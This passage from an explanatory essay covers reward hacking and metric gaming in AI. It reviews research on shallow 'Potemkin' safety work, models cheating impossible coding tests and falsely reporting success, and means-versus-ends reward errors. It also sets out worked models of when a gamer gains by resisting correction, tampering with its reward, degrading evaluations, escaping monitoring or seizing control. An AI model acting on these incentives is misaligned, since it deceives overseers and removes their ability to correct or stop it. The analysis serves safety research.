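which is roughly how much utility the principal gains by spending one more unit of resources on it. Suppose the metric has room for J attributes. The principal chooses the J with the highest sensitivity, and Theorem 3 guarantees that any small improvement in the metric is then a real improvement. Once the world has changed enough for the ranking to shift, the principal chooses again.

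If the first two of the same four goods start at 8 and the other two at 2, utility is −0.27. Utility is more sensitive to the scarce goods, so the principal rewards the agent for raising them. Each day the agent moves one unit from each plentiful good to a scarce one. After three days all four goods stand at 5, and utility reaches its maximum of −0.03. Unless the principal stops the agent then, it keeps moving units in the same direction, and by the sixth day utility is back to −0.27. If goods can fall no lower than −3, the first two reach that floor on the eleventh day, when utility is −40.2.

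The example shows why a metric's early success is weak evidence that it is safe to leave in place. Marklund and colleagues similarly prove that a flawed proxy can do some good if the agent's capability is constrained enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee holds only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with how often the principal checks. In the example, a principal who checked once a week would find utility at −0.74, already worse than at the start.

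The principal must also be able to see the whole state of the world, including the parts the metric leaves out. And the agent must not hinder the principal from changing the metric, a condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call essential to the solution. The bound premise therefore depends on the correction premise when the agent can take from what is unmeasured, and a gamer rewarded under the old metric may resist a new one.

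### Safety research that only looks good

Someone who games a metric can cause a very large loss without taking anything, if the task they neglect is important enough. Alex Mallen describes such a case in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*. Several AI developers have hoped to use AI systems for much of the research meant to make later systems safe. A fitness-seeker would do this research well only where someone might check it. Mallen calls the result "Potemkin work", after the village facades that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

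The same system might still be very good at making AI more capable. Researchers can test a capability improvement by running an experiment and seeing whether the scores go up, but it is much harder to tell whether a safety plan will work on a system that doesn't exist yet. Mallen therefore expects careless AI labour to hold back safety research more than capabilities research. Developers might enter a period of very fast progress with false confidence in their safety plans, or with no idea how good those plans are.

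*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that even if AI systems don't sabotage research on purpose, honest-looking research could persuade a developer that a dangerous system is safe. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch. Some may be mistakes that no human would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested.

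Several sound studies can together lead to a false conclusion. Suppose five studies all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as one in ten if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated studies to share more of their errors than human studies do, because the agents producing them have the same training and often the same weights.

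Bowkis and colleagues cite early signs of trouble. When developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. The researchers say many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. They worry more about harder tasks, because scientists in most fields find mistakes through later experiments, whereas a mistake about the safety of a powerful system might become apparent only after its release.

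All of this could happen in the economists' model, where the agent only moves its effort to whatever the principal measures. But a pure gamer may not be better than no agent here, although it looked better in the numerical example. A developer with no safety research knows that it has none and may decide to wait, while a developer with hundreds of convincing but shallow studies may go ahead. The principal then causes the damage by relying on work that the agent never did properly.

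Mallen notes that poor safety research could have other causes. An AI system might try hard at tasks that are difficult to check and still do them badly, because training gave it little useful feedback on them. He also suggests that careless AI labour could help if safety depends mainly on slowing AI down while humans do the research. It could give them some more time, though it might also leave society worse informed.

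He mainly proposes improving the reward in areas that matter for safety, especially towards the end of training. He thinks a fitness-seeker would respond quickly, because it only has to learn what now scores well and can work out the rest. In this respect it is easier to deal with than a schemer, which might do bad safety research on purpose so that later systems escape control. Developers could also reward research for how well it holds up over the following months, although a system that gamed this longer-term measure might do more harm.

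## When a very capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to ours

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's principal can see the whole state of the world and change the metric along the way. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues consider a designer who has to set the objective in advance. They work out how much information about the designer's preferences the objective would have to contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. Under their conditions, that may be more than anyone could supply.

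An objective is consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent reaches them. A deontological objective scores the actions themselves, as when a developer trains a system to imitate people. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. But they also reward every other route to a high score, and a very capable agent may find routes that nobody thought of.

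### Hostile, indifferent and ignorant agents

In the model, every outcome is worth between −1 and 1 to the designer. These values make up the true reward, $r^*$, which is too complicated to write down, so the designer gives the agent a proxy, $\hat{r}$. The agent learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected proxy reward.

The table shows what the designer might expect from different agents. The numbers are invented.

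| Agent | Value to the designer | Name of this level |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the environment and minimises the true reward | −0.9 | None |
| Knows the environment and pursues an unrelated goal | 0 | Primordial value, $\overline{V}$ |
| Any agent that is only just safe | 0.5 | Safety threshold, $V^\dagger$ |
| Knows nothing about the environment or the designer | 0.8 | Contemporary value, $V_0$ |

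A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. This is useless but does little harm, so the contemporary value is roughly what the designer had before any AI existed. Suppose instead that a superintelligent robot has to maximise the score that a second untrained network gives to its camera images. It would do everything in its power to bring about the highest-scoring images, and the result might look nothing like the world we know. Marklund and colleagues count any value below the safety threshold as catastrophic, and they let the threshold lie anywhere from slightly above the primordial value up to the contemporary value.

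The divergence premise still holds, because the indifferent agent leaves the designer far better off than the hostile one does. The bound premise doesn't help, because the outcome with the indifferent agent is still well below the threshold. The danger also comes from the agent's competence. In the electricity grid example, the agent needed skill to loosen the safety thresholds and alter the simulator. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single code change accepted, and the company would keep its existing grid.

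The argument depends on the gap between the indifferent agent and the ignorant one, which the paper assumes but doesn't prove. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues call one of their own earlier definitions "problematic" for a similar reason. It defined catastrophe by what a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. They avoid this problem by using orthogonal value instead (the Minecraft world of random blocks was an example). They also point out that random actions could be very harmful in some environments, which might include one where an agent controls the grid's switches directly and doesn't need anyone to accept its code.

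### How much a safe proxy has to convey

The main theorem measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The mutual information $\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat{r})$ is the number of bits the proxy reveals about the designer's true preferences. A k-bit message can convey at most k bits of information, so the designer's message to the agent must be at least $\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat{r})$ bits long.

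The other ingredient is attainability. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over all the environments the designer thinks possible. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and let b be the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Theorem 1 states that if the agent's expected value to the designer reaches the safety threshold, then

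$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat{r}) \ \geq\ \frac{1}{p}\; d(V^\dagger \,\|\, b)$$

where

$$d(v \,\|\, b) = v\log_2\frac{v}{b} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}.$$

The term d is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of odds are. Here it roughly measures how hard it is to raise the chance of a good outcome from b to $V^\dagger$. The factor 1/p multiplies this difficulty because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible.

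Marklund and colleagues prove a toy version that shows where the multiplication comes from. Each outcome is safe with probability b. The model divides the outcomes at random into 1/p piles, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent then takes that pile's favourite, the outcome with the highest proxy reward. Since the designer has to write the proxy before anyone knows which pile it will be, the favourite needs to be likely to be safe in most of the piles. Without any information, a pile's favourite would be safe only with probability b. Raising that probability to $V^\dagger$ takes d bits per pile, and the bits add up because information about one pile doesn't help with another. The designer can't reduce the total by concentrating on a few piles, because the number of bits needed for a pile rises faster and faster as its favourite's probability of being safe approaches 1.

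Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and b is 0.01. Then

$$d = 0.5\log_2 50 + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.82 - 0.49 = 2.33.$$

If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of 0.001, a safe proxy has to convey at least 2,330 bits. If its attainability is one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits.

### Whether this is too much to ask

Even 2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes, which fits on a phone. Getting that much information from people is harder. Developers often train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and each choice conveys at most one bit. A thousand people who each made a choice every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need a little over two years to make 2.3 billion choices. That would be expensive, but a large company could do it.

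For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues treat an outcome as the whole future course of requests, data and test logs, and they suggest that specifying just one might take terabytes. Any particular future is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would need a contingency plan listing millions or billions of possible futures.

The estimate of terabytes is doubtful, because it takes that much information to describe one exact future, while the designer only needs to pick out a safe one. If one future in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough. For d to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, b would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. b could be that small, since almost every random string of characters is gibberish and would make no sense as a log file. But the size of the result then depends heavily on how one counts outcomes.

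### Generalising from one outcome to another

Theorem 1 assumes that the designer's rewards for different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, learning that a blackout on Monday is bad gives an agent no information about whether a blackout on Tuesday is bad. This is probably the least realistic assumption in the paper, because real reward models are useful only if they generalise.

Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into categories. The agent knows that all outcomes within a category have the same value, but it still can't infer one category's value from another's. The bound is the same except that p becomes the attainability of the most attainable category. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much. If similar outcomes are either all attainable or all out of reach, a category is no easier to attain than any one of its members, and p doesn't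 change.

The result is very different if similar outcomes vary in whether they are attainable. Suppose a category contains 10,000 outcomes, each attainable with probability 0.001, independently of the others. At least one is then almost certain to be attainable, so 1/p falls from 1,000 to about 1 and the minimum falls from 2,330 bits to about 2.3.

Which case is more realistic depends on how broad the categories are. "The grid runs normally all year" covers a vast number of possible futures, and competent engineers can nearly always bring one of them about. But it also covers a year that ends with the grid on the edge of collapse, so those futures aren't all equally valuable. Narrower categories would fix this but are harder to attain. Theorem 2 therefore doesn't settle how much generalising helps, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment to later work.

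Independence also explains how the result of Marklund and colleagues can be stronger than that of Cross and colleagues, whose continuous version of the railway model has a similar theme. In that version, the designers check that the agent's values rarely differ from their own by more than a small tolerance, but some catastrophic set of values will pass however strict the check is. The proof adds a very thin spike to the humans' values at the worst possible state, so that the agent rates this state highest. Cross and colleagues admit that such a spike is unnatural and that the most natural proxies would probably be well aligned. Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues is about averages, so under its conditions every proxy that conveys too little does badly, including the natural ones. But when rewards are independent, the true reward itself consists entirely of spikes. If human values are fairly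 smooth, a reward model that has learned from many examples may do much better than the theorem suggests.

There is some evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which should make odd spikes less likely. Cross and colleagues don't think this settles the matter, because whether a function counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it.

A learned reward model may break two other assumptions. The first is that the proxy contains no information about the environment except what follows from the designer's preferences. A reward model built on a language model contains a great deal of information about how the world works and much of ordinary morality. This could matter a lot, because a designer who knew which pile was attainable would have to account for only that pile. The second assumption is that what people want is independent of what is attainable. Marklund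 and colleagues mention a reason to doubt this in their November paper, which is that people need oxygen, a plentiful resource on Earth, because they evolved here.

### A reward model that mistakes means for ends

Generalising can also go wrong in a systematic way that more data won't fix. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but an assistant that mistakes her means for her ends will keep cooking vegetables.

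Their main example has three states. A common state is worth 0, a means to an end is worth −1 because it is unpleasant, and the end itself is worth a large number, say 100. An agent trying to leave the common state has a small chance of succeeding at each step, say 1%. When it succeeds, it reaches the means and can go on to the end, after which it must return to the common state. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best any policy can do. The worst policy is to stay at the means forever, which earns −1 per step.

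Now suppose the reward model assigns the means a reward of 1 instead of −1 because it observes people heading there. A trip round then earns 101 in 102 steps, or about 0.99 per step, while staying at the means earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there, which is the worst possible result for the designer. The error of 2 is small compared with the reward of 100, but slightly larger than the difference between the best and worst true average rewards.

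The divergence premise holds in the 2026 model. It fails here, as it did in the railway junction example, perhaps partly because both examples offer so few options.

Marklund and colleagues also show how the error could arise from a common method of training reward models. People often choose between two situations by where they think each will lead, but the method assumes they choose by how good each situation is in itself. If people compare single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward measures only future prospects. The proof assumes unlimited data on people's choices, so a shortage of bits does not cause this failure. With longer sequences of steps, the learned reward mixes means and ends.

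Something like this has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. An agent trained with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the reward model had learned to reward being there. The researchers also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, first for a minute and then for longer. A reward model trained on transcripts might reward each minute of resistance. The AI therapist could then collect this reward indefinitely by never asking for more than a minute, whereas curing the patient would end the visits and the reward.

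Marklund and colleagues accept that a decent company would notice and fix this, although the next version might pursue some other means as an end. They also say that their definition of confusing means with ends is probably too strict to hold exactly in real cases, and that their theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example. Still, their work weakens the hope that reward models will be safe because they generalise from human judgments. Those judgments include many opinions about how to get things, and a model can learn these opinions very accurately but treat them as the things people want.

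### What a limited agent can gain

All of this concerns an agent that finds the very best policy by its own lights. Theorem 3 of Marklund and colleagues, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is about an agent that holds back. It starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies, and then favours those with a higher expected proxy reward, $\hat{f}(\pi)$:

$$P(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda \hat{f}(\pi)}$$

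Here $P_0$ is the random starting choice and λ is the optimisation pressure. The theorem is that if some of the starting policies may have a higher true reward than others, then some proxy and some positive level of pressure give the designer more than the contemporary value, however few bits the designer can convey. A little pressure shifts the odds towards policies that score well on the proxy, which helps on average if the proxy is even weakly related to the true reward.

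Suppose an agent can choose among 100 policies. Fifty are dull, with a true value of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0. Another 49 are helpful, with a true value of 0.9 and a proxy reward of 1. The last is ruinous, with a true value of −1 and a proxy reward of 2.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of the ruinous policy | Expected value to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.68 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.72 |
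| 2 | 12% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 75% | −0.53 |

The designer gains a little at first and then loses a lot. Developers already limit optimization pressure when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or stop the training early. But the theorem shows only that a good level of pressure exists, not how to find it, and a competitor may be willing to use more.

Cross and colleagues recommend another kind of limited agent called a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options. In this example, a quantilizer that picked from the top half would choose a helpful policy 98% of the time, for an expected value of 0.86. One that picked from only the top 1% would always choose the ruinous policy.

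*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes replacing the single objective with a family of proxies, each covering one aspect of the behaviour people want and each with its own threshold for acceptable performance. A system that stopped trying once it met every threshold would have less reason to look for extreme solutions. But if it went on to maximise some combination of the proxies, that combination would be a single objective, and Theorem 1 would apply under the same conditions as before.

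It is also unclear whether these results apply to the systems that companies release. Developers usually freeze a model's parameters before deploying it, so the deployed model no longer explicitly optimises anything. Some researchers worry that it may still behave as if it did, and Marklund and colleagues leave this as an open question. Their theorems fit a reward-seeker that works out what will score well in each new situation better than they fit a model that edits tests out of habit.

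### An objective that can change

Marklund and colleagues' theorems about catastrophe depend on the objective staying fixed, and they admit that fixing it in advance is a bad idea. The designer could instead watch the agent and give feedback, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about the designer's wishes from its surroundings. The designer would then have less to specify at the start. In the toy version, much of the effort goes into planning for piles that never turn up, which a designer who could wait and see would avoid. The researchers hope later work will establish when continual updating prevents a catastrophe.

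Updating the objective works only if the agent allows it, and Marklund and colleagues (2025) describe an odd way in which it might not. Suppose people want the agent to shut down. Steps towards shutting down are a means to that end, and a reward model that confuses means with ends will reward each step. The agent may keep taking such steps for as long as it can and never shut down, because shutting down would end the reward.

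## Why a capable gamer can gain by resisting correction

The hopeful argument depends on the principal repairing the metric in time, as do formal results such as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. The main objection is that a gamer has a reason to hinder the repair, and a capable one may do so.

### What repair costs the gamer

The general idea behind this reply is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals find the same means useful. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out an early version in 2008. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a leading statement of it by the philosopher Nick Bostrom from 2012. Bostrom claims that getting certain things makes an agent more likely to succeed across many different goals and circumstances, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. Money and survival are obvious candidates,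 since both would help someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to collect stamps.

Philosophers dispute how much follows from this. Thorstad argues that an agent may find power useful without being willing to seize it regardless of the harm to others. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim but thinks it may have limited use for prediction. The gamer's case is narrower because it concerns only preventing repair, and one can roughly estimate the gain from that.

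An exploit earns reward only until the principal repairs it. The gamer then loses the difference between the reward it would have earned from the exploit and the reward it can earn after the repair. A gamer that cares about its future reward will therefore prevent the repair if it can do so by giving up less than it would lose.

None of these steps involves the principal's welfare, so the motive premise can be true throughout. The harm arises because the things a principal needs to repair a metric, such as trustworthy records, people who report problems and the power to change or stop the agent, are also needed for much else. When Atlanta's schools punished a test monitor for reporting cheating, other staff learned to keep quiet.

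An honest agent doesn't have this reason to resist. If its reward already matches what the principal wants, repairing the metric doesn't reduce that reward, although shutting the agent down might.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems in the field, warned briefly that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop". It added that if the reward depends on a human, the agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

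### When resistance pays

Suppose an exploit yields a gamer a payoff of 1 in each period and honest work yields 0.1. At the end of each period there is a 20% chance that the principal repairs the metric, after which only honest work yields a payoff. At the start, the gamer can give up 5 units of payoff to resist repair. If the resistance succeeds, the exploit lasts permanently, and if it fails, the exploit ends immediately.

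A gamer that cares about 50 periods can expect the exploit to last about 5 of them if it doesn't resist. Its expected total is then 9.5, made up of 50 × 0.1 for the work it could always do and 5 × 0.9 for the exploit's extra reward. If it resists and succeeds with probability p, its expected total is 5 + 45p − 5, or 45p. Resisting therefore gives a higher expected total when p is above 9.5/45, or about 21%.

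A gamer that cares about only 3 periods would never resist. Even if it were certain to succeed, it would gain 3 and lose 5, whereas it can expect about 2.5 by leaving the principal alone.

More generally, let T be the number of periods, q the chance of repair in each, c the cost of resisting and g the exploit's extra pay over honest work. Resistance pays if

$$p > \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{1-(1-q)^T}{q} + \frac{c}{g}\right)$$

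The first term in the brackets is the number of periods the exploit would probably last anyway. The second is the cost of resisting, measured in periods of extra pay.

| Periods the gamer cares about | Pay for honest work | Resistance pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | Never pays |
| 50 | 0.1 | 21% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 30% |
| 50 | 0.9 | Never pays |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
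| 1,000 | 0.9 | 5.5% |

The length of the horizon makes the biggest difference, because the gamer bears the loss from resisting once but benefits in every later period. Capability matters because it raises p, the chance that resistance succeeds. Over 50 periods, a gamer with a 15% chance of success does not resist, but the same gamer does when its chance reaches 30%. Its earlier good behaviour would not have predicted the change. Generous pay for honest work removes the incentive to resist over 50 periods, but it does not do so over 1,000.

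Faster repair makes the correction premise hold better, but it also increases what a gamer gains by defeating correction. If the chance of repair were only 2% a period, a gamer with a 50-period horizon would need a 75% chance of success before resistance was worthwhile, because the exploit would probably last for most of that time anyway. If repair were certain after the first period, a 13% chance would be enough. This is not a good argument for slow repair, because slow repair lets the gaming continue and a watchful principal is probably harder to resist.

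### An action that a weaker agent lacks

In the earlier example, the software agent earned a reward of 6 for honest work, 10 for rewriting the tests and 1 for deleting the code. Suppose the agent becomes capable enough to rewrite the tests and also block any repair. This fourth action earns it 12 and leaves the principal at −45.

The gamer now takes the fourth action, only because 12 is more than 10. The principal's loss jumps from 2 to 45, out of a possible 50, though the gamer is as indifferent to that loss as before. The divergence premise still holds, since deleting the code remains the most harmful action and a zero-sum adversary would still choose it. But the gap between the losses the gamer and the adversary cause has shrunk from 48 to 5.

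The numbers are invented, but the reward and the harm rise together here for a reason. Blocking repair increases the reward because the exploit lasts longer. It also leaves the principal unable to fix this fault or any later one in its own software.

New abilities won't necessarily have this effect. If the agent also became so good at fixing faults that honest work earned it 13, it would choose honest work. The result depends on which option improves faster, and the table can't show that.

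### Agents that intervene in their own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably try to secure its reward in this way. Their argument starts from what an agent can learn about the source of its reward. In an interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment about a magic box.

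The box displays a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to an agent as its reward. This removes the usual difficulty of choosing a metric, because the box is always right. But the agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. Its reward could be the number on the box or whatever number the camera reads. The two numbers have always been the same, so the agent can't tell from the past which explanation is correct.

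Cohen lists six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will test its hypotheses if the answer is worth the trouble.
3. It doesn't begin by thinking the box explanation far more likely than the camera explanation.
4. Tests are cheap.
5. It has a wide enough range of actions that some plan would give it lasting control.
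6. It can beat a less capable opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

A simple test would be to put a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The agent's reward would follow the paper, so the agent would reject the box explanation and try to control what the camera sees.

Cohen argues that if the agent stopped at its piece of paper, people would notice and switch it off, and it would lose all its later reward. Minor tampering is therefore a poor plan for an agent with a long horizon, and the best plans leave nobody able to interfere. Even once it is fairly safe, the agent has no obvious reason to stop protecting itself, because it could still raise its chance of keeping full reward for a million years from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, perhaps by building defences against comets. That would take energy, some of which people would want for growing food.

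This is a problem for both the bound premise and the correction premise, because even a pupil with full marks can always make it a little less likely that someone will cancel those marks. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

The conclusion depends on the assumptions, and Cohen agrees that some agents don't meet them. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards shouldn't behave like this, because testing would use up much of the time it cares about. A chess program would probably fail the third assumption, because the idea that it gets rewarded for winning is much simpler than the idea that it is on a planet where a computer judges its games. The assumption is more plausible for an agent whose work already requires it to understand computers and cameras.

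One of the interviewers suggested occasionally covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could then believe its reward is what the camera sees except when someone signals otherwise. He thought enough such complications might make the camera explanation too unwieldy for the agent to take seriously, and wanted people to look into it.

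Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* also challenges the starting point, arguing that an agent trained with reward needn't want it. Cohen replies that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be trying to do, and that it could also interfere with whatever it treats that way. This seems right for a system that discovers its goal as it goes along, but it is less convincing for a language model that receives its task in words and no longer learns from rewards once people are using it. The experiments on o3 do suggest that training can teach a model to follow its grader over the people the grader stands in for, which is a little like preferring the camera to the box. But in those tests the model adjusted its work to suit the grader and didn't try to control it.

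Cohen told Hear This Idea that several advanced agents probably wouldn't keep each other in check, because the most capable one could promise the others full reward for ever if they stayed out of its way, and they would have no reason to refuse. One interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried and failed to take over the world, which is some evidence that the fifth assumption is demanding. Cohen agreed that it is hard, but thought a stand-off between two rival agents would be unstable.

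It may also be possible to design agents that don't meet the assumptions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Cohen and Hutter, describes an agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome among the hypotheses it takes seriously. One such hypothesis is that its reward depends on how satisfied its operators really are. Seizing control of the reward would score badly under that hypothesis, so the agent doesn't try it, even as an experiment. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes other design principles that would remove the incentive to tamper. Cohen thinks someone would have to build such an agent deliberately, because ordinary progress in reinforcement learning is more likely to produce the dangerous kind.

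### From gaming an evaluation to degrading it

An agent can also hinder correction by becoming harder to judge, without seizing anything. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang conjecture that once an agent is capable enough, it moves from neglecting what the evaluation leaves out to degrading the evaluation itself.

They begin with an assumption that involves no scheming. If B is the effort an agent has available, which they use as a measure of capability, and $K_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of aspects of quality that the evaluation really covers, then

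$$\frac{\partial K_{\text{eff}}}{\partial B} \leq 0$$

More capable agents produce longer and more intricate work, but a fixed evaluation covers no more of it and perhaps less. Wang and Huang then let the agent deliberately degrade the evaluation. The agent uses m of its budget B for this and the rest for the task, and coverage falls to $K(m) = K_0 - h(m)$, where h(m) is the coverage lost.

The first conjecture is that there is a threshold amount of effort, B*, and an agent with less than this to spend puts all of it into the task. When effort is scarce, each unit achieves a lot on the task. As the agent gets more effort to spend, each extra unit achieves less on the task, until at some point the agent gains more by degrading the evaluation.

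Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an agent's output on a task is the square root of the effort it puts in, and its reward equals that output. Each unit of effort it puts into degrading the evaluation adds 0.05 to its reward and lowers the principal's payoff by 0.02.

| Effort available | Spent on the task | Spent on degrading the evaluation | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
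| 100 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 8 |
| 400 | 100 | 300 | 4 |

The threshold here is 100, where another unit of work on the task earns only 0.05. Greater capability in the agent helps the principal up to that threshold and hurts beyond it. The agent's objective is the same in every row of the table, and only its capability changes. Wang and Huang's second conjecture is that something like this can happen in general, and they call the harmful range a capability trap. They present it as an economic account of Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong.

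Wang and Huang acknowledge that they haven't proved either conjecture. They argue that a threshold exists because the returns from degradation start below the returns from work and end above them, so the two must cross. A full proof would also have to show that the returns don't cross back, which depends on details the paper leaves open. The assumption about coverage is plausible but uncertain, because developers may also use more capable AI systems to improve the evaluation.

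In the part of the model that Wang and Huang prove results about, the agent earns reward for its work on every aspect the evaluation covers, so reducing the coverage would lower its reward. The conjecture therefore requires a separate gain from manipulation that grows with capability, which the paper assumes without deriving. The gain of 0.05 a unit in the table is also an assumption. A longer-lasting exploit, as in the repair example, would be one source of such a gain.

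If the conjectures are right, better coverage may help only below the threshold. Wang and Huang conclude that developers should design evaluations to be both accurate and hard to degrade. They think testing the conjectures would require sufficiently capable systems.

### Securing a cheap reward by force

In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen accepts that developers could satisfy many fitness-seekers with few resources, but argues that a capable enough one might still take control to make sure of its reward. He calls this outcome enforcement. As long as people control the reward, the system depends on their decisions, which are hard to predict and may be especially so while AI is upsetting the balance of power between them. Once the system is confident that it can take what it wants and defend it, doing so may be more reliable than cooperating.

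Cohen's agent defends its camera against comets for much the same reason. In both cases, the reward takes few resources to provide, which limits what the system gains from having it but not what the system might do to protect it.

Mallen himself is somewhat sceptical that a wish for reward on a single episode would directly motivate taking over the whole world. The risk depends heavily on how large an episode the system believes it is in. A system told to advance the frontier of AI has more scope and more reason to remove its developer's control than one told to improve a single step of training on a small budget. Developers could split large projects into small tasks for separate agents, although Mallen expects the agents would then work together less well, as in a bureaucracy.

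Commercial pressure may make fitness-seekers more likely to cooperate against their developer. If a developer trains a system on its real work and rewards each action for its contribution to the success of the whole deployment, the system may come to treat the deployment as one long episode. Its separate actions would then serve a common goal, and it would lose the selfishness that makes such cooperation less likely.

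A weaker system might come to resist correction in stages. Mallen thinks it could start with a fairly minor reason for wanting to work unmonitored. Once it has escaped monitoring, it has something to hide. Either people will eventually find out, or something must stop them from finding out while they can still correct it. Atlanta's leaders faced a similar choice each time an outsider asked for records. The system may also behave more strangely the longer it thinks without supervision.

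Mallen also doubts that a system capable of taking over would still be a fitness-seeker. It might have acquired more ambitious goals by then, or developers might have found more direct ways to shape AI systems' goals. But he concludes that if a system still seeks fitness when it could easily take control, there is a high risk that it will take control.

### Paying a gamer to cooperate

If a system's incentive to take control depends on the gap between what it has and what it could get, a developer can try to close the gap. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, also by Mallen, proposes giving AI systems nearly everything they want that is cheap to provide, as long as nobody catches them undermining their developer's control. He compares this to feeding people. A good person can be motivated by hunger, even though it isn't a noble motive. Almost anyone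 would steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure people can eat without stealing.

Suppose a system gets 99% of what it could hope for by cooperating, and gets nothing if it tries to take control and fails. If it wants only cheap things, it should cooperate unless its chance of success is above

$$0.99 \times P(\text{the developer keeps its word})$$

If the system is 90% sure the developer will keep its word, it needs an 89% chance of success before a takeover is worth trying. If it is only 50% sure, the required chance of success falls to about 50%.

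The repair example shows why the threat of losing the payment matters. A failed attempt to resist cost the gamer only its exploit, and over 1,000 periods a gamer paid 0.9 for honest work would resist even with a 5.5% chance of success. If failure instead ended all its reward, it would need a chance of about 91%. The threat deters resistance much less when the principal pays little for honest work. With a payment of 0.1, it raises the required chance from 1.1% to only 11%.

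Mallen illustrates the benefit with a scenario by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an AI called Alex sometimes hides flaws in its work to get more reward. The developers penalise the flaws they catch, which selects for an Alex that is better at not getting caught. Eventually they see no misbehaviour, and Alex takes control. If they had found out what Alex wanted and reliably provided it, Alex would have had less to gain from hiding flaws and much more to lose from a failed takeover.

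Finding out what a system wants could be hard. Mallen suggests offering it real choices between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and adjusting the payment until the system is roughly indifferent between the two. When he tried a simple version on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own, though it once chose a donation to charity. It may have been telling the truth, or it may have thought admitting to preferences would look bad.

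Payment also fails if the system doesn't believe the offer. Developers strongly influence what their systems believe, so a system has some reason to doubt any promise that seems to come from them. Mallen therefore wants developers to keep their promises even in experiments. A system might also overestimate its chance of taking control and try when it would do better to accept the offer.

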